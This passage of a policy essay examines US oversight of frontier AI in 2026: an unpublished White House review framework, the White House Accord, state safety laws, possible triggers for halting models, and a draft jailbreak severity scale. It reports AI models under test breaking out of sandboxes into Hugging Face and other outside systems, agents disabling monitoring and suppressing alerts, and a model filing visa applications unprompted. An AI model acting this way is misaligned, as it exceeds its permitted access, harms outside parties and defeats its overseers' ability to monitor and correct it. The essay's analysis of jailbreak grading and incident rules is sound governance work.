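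According to OpenAI, officials supported a broad launch soon, provided the extra testing raised no concerns. Such a loose condition gives a developer no standard to measure its model against, which would have mattered a great deal if officials had found something they disliked. But on 8 July, 12 days into the preview, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light".

### The unpublished framework

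On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to go through the framework the June order had called for. The companies agreed to it, and the administration decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the briefing, whose accounts appear in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

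By these accounts, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) that are state of the art and present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either "state of the art" or "national security risk". A developer can submit such a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to the finished product as possible. Officials from several parts of the administration run the review, so no single agency is responsible for the result.

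During the review, the model is supposed to stay in a high-security environment where every use is logged, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it. If that is right, the framework temporarily restricts internal deployment, which would burden a company whose staff rely on its newest model.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, and their developers disagree about whether that helps them. They avoid a month's delay, but some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Even companies that publish weights don't know whether they could choose to submit a model. The exclusion is odd from a safety point of view, because a review before release is the last chance to stop an open-weight model. It also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials, though a voluntary American review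 would probably not have reached those anyway.

Smaller developers' more basic complaint was that they weren't at the discussion of the framework. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended. Smaller developers have to guess what the government expects of a new model, which the companies that attended already know.

On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump that the framework "must be public" and that the government should develop it transparently (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington non-profit that campaigns for enforceable federal AI rules, had already argued in August that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, objected to the choice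 of agency, arguing that oversight belongs in a civilian body "where it can be seen and questioned".

### The White House Accord

The government's next agreement with developers was public. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Several of these companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Accord commits each company to four layers of control, and on 3 December the White House announced deadlines for them. The table lists the Accord's terms and these deadlines. The terms are quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* and summarised in Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'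 Safety Accord*. The deadlines come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What the company undertakes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
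| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

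None of the four layers provides for a halt. The Accord comes closest when it requires that any issues be "remediated", but a company could satisfy that by withdrawing a model, adding a filter or changing a test procedure. The company chooses the remedy, overseen by its own board. The signatories set no level of danger at which they must act, and they gave neither the auditor nor the government the power to stop a deployment.

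The auditor assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. The value of the audit will therefore depend largely on the minimum standards due in January. The companies set these for themselves, although they have also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the signatories said only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

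Officials have since taken a harder tone. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately. This followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders warned that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated", but they did not propose a rule to enforce this. When the group adopted its charter on 15 October, it discussed no new laws or regulations (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its vice chairs is building a system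 through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Officials might base a halt on facts from that system, but they would still need criteria for when to order one.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials already do what a licensing office would do. They determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank accepts that no single step created such a system, but argues that the steps together did. The government forced Anthropic's models offline on 12 June, OpenAI accepted a limited preview two weeks later, and the wide launch of GPT-5.6 followed the administration's approval. Critics on the other side of politics have used the same term. Adam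 Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

The administration responds that companies take part by choice and that the danger is real. In the June order, Trump presented the system as a way to protect the country without "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, gives priority to defending military and civilian government networks. The White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The companies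 at the August meeting agreed to the framework.

The security argument justifies some form of early access, since a model that can find unknown software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them. It is a weaker argument for keeping the whole framework secret. Publishing the hacking tests might help attackers or let developers train their models to pass, but it would be much less risky to publish the definition of a covered model or how a company can contest a decision.

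The licensing argument has gaps too. The Center for American Progress treats it as certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind, but it cites no threat against OpenAI, and the company's stated reason is consistent with either fear or ordinary cooperation. The think tank also calls the export order a "stark contradiction" of Trump's no-licensing clause, but the clause only prevents one section of the June order from being read as authorising licensing. It does not limit the powers that other laws give the Commerce Department, and Lutnick relied on export law. The administration could therefore comply with the clause and still block a model under another law, so the clause protects developers less than it first appears to.

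Both sides accept that the government may sometimes need to act against a model. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It mainly fears favouritism. For example, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and turn down the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such favouritism without published criteria.

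### What a refusal would cost

A developer that declined to submit a model under the June order would break no law. Officials might then use a compulsory power instead, as the administration says it did with Anthropic. Anthropic disputes that account, but other developers still have to plan around it. An "is informed" letter could cut a developer off from all its foreign customers within hours of its declining a request.

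By comparison, cooperation caused little disruption. OpenAI spent 12 days in a limited preview with about 20 customers, while Anthropic's public model was unavailable to everyone for 18 days and returned with a list of new commitments from the company. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using and OpenAI only had to delay one. Still, a company facing the next request would probably cooperate as OpenAI did, even if it thought the government's legal position was weak, because if it sued, it might lose most of a model's commercial lead while waiting for a ruling.

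Anthropic has less freedom than its competitors to refuse a voluntary review. The terms on which it got Fable 5 back also cover future models, so Commerce could treat a refusal as a breach and reimpose the controls.

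## Defining the violations that can trigger a halt

Commerce Secretary Lutnick kept the right to reimpose his order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but he published no criteria for doing so. A rules-based procedure needs a written trigger, so that a developer knows in advance which facts would allow someone to halt its model. To write one, lawmakers have to decide which companies and models to cover, what must have happened, and whose finding counts as proof.

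### Anthropic's four violations

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes a set of duties for developers and then describes one way to give a government agency power over unsafe models. The agency would review what developers and their outside evaluators publish, and could act if it found any of these violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations. A system card describes one model's tests, abilities and limits, while a risk report covers the dangers of all the developer's models and comes out at least every six months.
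- The independent evaluator was not disinterested enough or not qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek remedies ranging from fines to limits on models already in use, subject to checks such as a requirement to go to court. Anthropic offers all this as a possible approach and does not firmly recommend it.

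Even for a missing document, which looks like the easiest violation to prove, someone first has to decide whether the document was due. Under Anthropic's wording, a developer must provide a system card when it releases a model for "general access" that is materially more capable than its earlier models or has materially weaker safeguards. A developer could avoid this duty by calling a release a minor update. It also wouldn't have to provide a card for a model it gave only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos, although its next risk report would have to cover that model.

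Anthropic would bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer and require that the people doing the review have no major conflicts of interest. It leaves open how to judge evaluators' qualifications, and suggests licences, published standards, ratings or case-by-case review. Under case-by-case review, an agency could reject an evaluator after seeing a result it disliked. Anthropic worries that developers will look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government could assign highly rated ones at random. It concedes that there is no mature market of evaluators yet, so in the first years a developer might struggle to find anyone who clearly qualifies.

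Anthropic says the evaluator should receive unredacted reports, the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to questions. It gives no minimum number of days for the evaluation. A developer that handed over a model on Friday for a Monday release would surely be in violation, but one that allowed two weeks could not be sure whether it had complied. Lawmakers could set a minimum, though every developer might then offer only that.

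Only the last violation concerns danger, and the developer or the evaluator must make the finding. One of Anthropic's optional checks would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk. That would stop officials from halting a model on a hunch, but it would also give a developer a strong reason never to call the risk "significant" in its own assessment. The evaluator is supposed to correct for this, because it must publish any disagreement with the developer's overall judgement of the risk.

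Under these definitions, Amazon's report on Fable 5 could not have counted as an independent evaluation in the June dispute, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. With the optional check in place, the officials' own conclusion would not have counted either. A finding by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, might have counted, because Anthropic wants the government eventually to be able to do the evaluator's work. So unless CAISI had made such a finding or some document was missing, Anthropic's rules would have kept Fable 5 online. That is a good result if the evidence was as weak as Anthropic says, but it also favours the company that drafted the rules.

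Surprisingly, the four violations that could lead to a halt do not include making misleading statements about compliance, which Anthropic would prohibit, or failing to report serious incidents, for which it would fine developers. They also do not include a developer's breach of its own safety framework, the published document in which it explains how it assesses risks and decides whether to release a model.

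### Which companies and which dangers

Anthropic's proposed rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. California, New York and Illinois set the computing threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and reserve most duties for companies with gross revenue above $500 million. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on AI research but had no revenue would fall under Anthropic's rules but be exempt from most of the states' duties.

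*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls thresholds based purely on computing power arbitrary because they do not measure actual risk. It proposes that regulators focus on "material" risks, which are large enough, or hard enough to reverse, that they could disrupt human health or financial markets. Anthropic partly agrees. It expects the computing power needed to train a dangerous model to fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities be added over time. But a model must be tested before anyone knows whether it meets a capability threshold, whereas a developer can estimate how much computing power the model will use before training starts.

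The framework covers four categories of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, AI systems that escape human control, and automated research that could speed up any of the others. The three states use a different list. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

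That last condition could exclude the kind of hacking officials feared in June, in which foreign military intelligence services would use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A person directing a model through an attack provides human oversight, so even a very destructive attack could fall outside the state definition. Anthropic's category of offensive cyber operations has no such condition. But Anthropic also recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, and lawmakers who adopted both the category and that definition would have to reconcile them.

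SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a "foundation model", the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's main defence in June was that other models could produce the same output, which would not by itself meet the California exclusion.

### What three states require

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, and the first to require yearly outside audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the current text of New York's RAISE Act, both copy California's definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four events:

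- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

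New York's lawmakers originally passed a much stronger bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the table compares with the three current laws.

| | California | New York, current | Illinois | New York, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None separate |
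| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | $30 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Ban on deploying a model that is too dangerous | No | No | No | Yes |
| Court order to stop such a deployment | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the three current laws gives anyone the power to halt a model because it is dangerous. The closest are New York's and Illinois's, which bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mostly contains names, addresses, owners and contact details, so even an extremely dangerous model would comply with this rule if its developer had filed one. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

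The penalties are also small, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too, but the penalty clauses do not apply to them.

The deadlines are less strict than they look because they run only from when the developer discovers the incident or, in New York and Illinois, learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company that monitors its models badly will usually find out later, and so gets more time. The Illinois audit might expose poor monitoring, but the auditor only has to check whether the developer has complied with the law, not judge how dangerous its models are.

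### The ban that New York dropped

Under the 2025 version of RAISE, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. New York's attorney general could enforce this ban by asking a court for an injunction.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that omits the ban and the injunction. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the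 amendment replaced much of the text with language similar to California's but kept several of the original provisions. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Hochul had a point about specificity, since the bill did not define an unreasonable risk and two competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model posed one. Courts apply similar standards to cars and medicines, but there they can draw on decades of accident records and earlier rulings. Lawmakers could have kept the ban and tied it to a named test or an evaluator's finding. Instead they removed the only provision in any of these state laws that could have let a court stop a release because it was dangerous.

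The amendment also narrowed two definitions. The 2025 text defined deploying a model to include the developer's own use of it, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. Under the current text, as in California and Illinois, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to someone else. The original definition of "safety incident" did not require anyone to have been hurt. It included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or the critical failure of a technical control, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

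### Federal proposals

The main bill in Congress follows the states' current approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as a transparency regime for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers would publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and would hire government-licensed auditors to check them twice a year. An auditor that suspected a breach could tell the federal or a state attorney general, who could take enforcement action.

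Cato likes this design because it leaves developers free to manage risks as they see fit, while creating records that regulators can use if something goes wrong. The design is weak as a basis for a halt because those records help officials decide who was at fault after an accident but do not set a level of danger at which a model must come offline. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, though not general laws or common-law claims.

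Beier and MacCarthy favour a stronger system, in which every frontier model would need a government licence based on an independent audit. If regulators did not object within a fixed time, the audit would be deemed approved. Officials would not need to prove a violation to keep a new model off the market, because the developer could not launch it without approval. Beier and MacCarthy add that any new law will achieve little if the executive branch can still bypass it with an export control letter.

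Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This seems a little harsh on Anthropic, whose framework would treat a finding of significant remaining risk as a violation, though only as an option. That finding would depend on the developer and an evaluator, with no government standard for either to apply. ARI wants the government to set the standards, with a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment when a developer breaks them or its model poses substantial risks to public safety.

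### Bright lines and broad standards

Lawyers call a rule a bright line if anyone can apply it by checking a simple fact, such as whether a company filed a report by 1 March. A broad standard, such as "unreasonable risk", requires judgement.

Bright-line rules let developers know in advance what can trigger a halt, and leave officials little room for favouritism. But they also cover harmless models whose developers missed a deadline, and don't cover dangerous models whose paperwork is complete. A developer can game them by training just below a computing threshold, or by publishing a report that covers every required heading but reveals almost nothing.

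A broad standard can cover dangers that its drafters did not foresee. But a developer can hire experts to argue that its risks are reasonable, and officials can stretch the standard to cover a company they dislike. The June order had the same drawbacks, and there was no published text for Anthropic to argue about.

California's regulation of driverless cars shows one way to combine the two. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to deploy its cars and to test them without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented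 safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown the department video of the crash only up to the taxi's first stop, and the department learned about the dragging from another government agency.

Cruise maintained that it had shown regulators the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later reported that staff had tried to play it, but that internet problems probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. Staff had also failed to point out the dragging. The firm found no evidence that staff had intended to deceive anyone.

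The combination made the case for a suspension much stronger. One crash, started by another driver, is fairly weak evidence of how safe a whole fleet is, and Cruise could have argued about accident rates for months. But the DMV relied on Cruise for much of its evidence. Once it believed the company had left out the worst part of a crash, it had little reason to accept Cruise's assurances about the rest of the fleet. An AI regulator would depend on developers even more, because outsiders can't see most of what a model does.

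A similar trigger for AI could apply when there is credible evidence of serious danger and the developer has withheld or misstated important facts about it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether honest mistakes count. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption is fair for fines but may be too generous for a temporary halt, because false information impairs a regulator's judgment whether or not anyone meant to mislead it. A concealment trigger would not cover a developer that openly discloses a grave danger and keeps deploying the model, so it could only supplement a trigger based on risk.

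The DMV also had the advantage of being able to suspend the permits Cruise needed to operate. AI developers in the United States hold no equivalent permits, and the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois are a poor substitute.

### Testing the definitions on the 2026 break-ins

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable, unreleased research system. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

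The states' incident definition applies to any frontier model, so it would not have mattered that one model was not on sale. The report form even includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. There were no reported deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion of damage, so only the deception clause could apply. The exception for tests probably would not help OpenAI, because it had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But escaping from a test environment is not necessarily deceiving the developer, and a prosecutor would have to show both deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

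Under New York's 2025 text, the answer would probably have been different. Models had acted without a user's request and an important technical control had failed, which together are fairly good evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to report. The state still could not have applied its ban on dangerous deployment to the test itself, because evaluation did not count as deployment.

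The break-in would not have directly triggered a halt under Anthropic's framework either, because an incident is not one of its four violations and a model under test is hard to describe as posing a risk "as deployed". The break-in could have led to a halt only if an evaluator had later cited it in finding that OpenAI's deployed models posed a significant risk.

Anthropic's own cases give the same result. Between July and September it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models under evaluation had broken into real outside systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, the company judged the behaviour reckless and misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. If that is right, the deception clause does not apply. The rest of the definition does not apply either, because the incidents caused no deaths, injuries or enormous damage. Whether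 the deception clause applies depends heavily on who investigates, and here Anthropic assessed its own models.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta argues the company's conduct is a "public nuisance" and its safety promises were deceptive. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, neither of which the state could obtain under SB 53's penalty clause. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that the company has since published independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

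### Internal use and companies' own thresholds

The break-ins support the broader objection that triggers that depend on release miss much of the risk because it arises earlier, while only the developer's own staff are using the model. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. This behavior fits the states' deception clause better than the Hugging Face break-in does, though to qualify it would still have to materially increase catastrophic risk.

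Current state laws regulate internal use mainly through reporting. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage it and send the state a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months. Anthropic would require risk reports to cover internal models only if they are substantially riskier than those it serves to customers. Beier and MacCarthy would apply federal law to whoever provides a model to the public. This prevents developers and the companies that build on their models from passing responsibility to each other, but it leaves out research systems that are never sold.

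A halt that covers internal use could stop safety research along with ordinary office work, since the same model may do both, and could take away the tool that engineers need for a repair. New York's 2025 approach drew a reasonable line by treating a developer's own use as deployment but exempting training and evaluation. It would have needed a separate rule for tests that can reach outside systems.

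For now, only thresholds that companies set for themselves would stop internal work, and these have not proved durable. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision critics cited in a November statement calling Anthropic unsafe, The Next Web reported. Four months after dropping the commitments, Anthropic was proposing that governments be able to block dangerous models. The two positions are compatible if the main problem is competition, because a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

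OpenAI kept its threshold, but it is unclear whether one of its models has crossed it. The company has pledged to pause development at the "critical" level of risk until it can build better controls. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in may have met the definition. As of 29 July, OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied this. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it, and in August it stopped part of its training for two weeks. People can reasonably disagree about whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target, but because the policy is voluntary, OpenAI alone decides whether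 the threshold has been met.

State law makes these promises partly enforceable, since a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it describes the plan honestly.

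A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need permission. The law may discourage precise commitments, because a developer can be fined for breaking a promise to pause at a defined level but is much harder to catch breaking a promise only to "consider appropriate measures." According to ARI, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises within the past two years.

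Many people at the companies also doubt that a voluntary pause can work. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

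## Judging how serious a violation is

Most proposed triggers for a halt depend on how serious the risk is. Anthropic's framework uses the term "significant" risk, New York's abandoned ban used "unreasonable" risk, and OpenAI promises to pause at a "critical" level. Before anyone can halt a model on such grounds, someone has to show that the finding is true and judge how serious it is.

If lawmakers treated every jailbreak as serious instead of grading them by severity, every model would have to go offline. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay for security professionals, cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

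### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, just after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points. The total gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical).

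| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond tools they already have | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
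| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

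Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models, so a technique could help expert hackers a lot and still be awkward to use. If most of a technique's output is useless, its capability gain is lower, because the attacker needs hacking expertise to pick out the parts that work.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input), like those in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

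Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so the scale is "logarithmic in spirit". Adding points on a logarithmic scale multiplies the underlying quantities, which makes sense here because a technique that is twice as powerful and reaches twice as many attackers is roughly four times as bad. But a score of zero multiplies by one, so a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still receive points for being public and easy to use. To prevent this, Anthropic stops scoring if the capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0.

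Adding points also means that very different jailbreaks can get the same total. In an example with invented scores, a secret technique gives experts enormous help against one vulnerability but is hard to use (4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5). Another is moderately easy to find and gives slight help with a few tasks (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5). Both start at the same level, although the first could be far more dangerous if the vulnerability is in software that hospitals and banks use.

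Anthropic lets the grader raise the level above the one the points give, but never lower it. It suggests three reasons for raising it, though graders may use others: a single output is severe enough on its own, a fix is unlikely soon, or the jailbreak is materially worse when combined with other unresolved findings.

The ban on lowering a grade offers limited protection because the points depend on judgement. A company that wanted a low grade could score the capability gain as zero and avoid scoring the other axes. An official who wanted a high grade could raise a minor finding to critical and give a reason that isn't on the list. If a legal halt depended on the grade, the grader would have to publish the points and explain any increase.

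The scale also favors Anthropic's position in the June dispute. If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, so it would be CJS-0 no matter how easy it was to find or use. Officials were more worried about how powerful Fable 5 was without its safeguards, which none of the four axes measures directly. A grader can score only what testers have gotten out of a model, which may be less than a determined attacker would get with the same technique.

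### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, a flaw in the free logging component Log4j, scores 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale for software flaws and the model for Anthropic's scale. Many Java programs use Log4j. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021, and attackers could use it to do almost anything, from stealing data to installing ransomware.

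The CJS scale rates a jailbreak by how much the model adds to an attacker's existing tools. Anthropic imagines a user jailbreaking a model in December 2021 and getting it to find Log4Shell, which Anthropic assumes no other tool could do at the time. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak is severe. If someone got the same output from a model today, the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10, because CVSS rates the flaw itself.

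A severity grade can become outdated quickly. Log4j's maintainers released a patch within about a month of the vulnerability's discovery, so a halt based on the original grade could soon have lost much of its justification even though the model hadn't changed. A grade used to justify a halt therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that abilities that are advanced today may become routine in defensive work, which is a reason to let the baseline move. Anthropic adds that if many available models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too.

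But Log4Shell is an easy case because defenders had already responded to it. A rival model that can find the same unknown flaws only gives attackers a second source. If several developers released dangerous models in the same month, each could point to the others, and a jailbreak of any of them might score zero even though the overall danger had risen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

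It also matters whether a rival model still counts as an existing tool when it has been jailbroken. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. If jailbroken rivals count, the least secure capable model on the market lowers the grade given to jailbreaks of every other developer's models. Anthropic's draft refers to "publicly deployed resources" but leaves unclear whether these include jailbroken models.

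### What the scale leaves out

The CJS scale covers only hacking. It has no level for a jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, even though biological weapons are one of the four risks in Anthropic's proposed law.

Other organisations do test whether jailbroken models help with biological or chemical weapons. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets such help. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rate is 6.2% for biological weapons and 5.7% for chemical weapons. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, describes a severity scale from 0 to 10 and includes a test for content about weaponizing anthrax. Gray Swan measures how readily safeguards fail, and 0DIN's anthrax test checks what the text contains. A biological version of capability gain would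 have to measure how much closer a user would get to a working weapon, which neither does.

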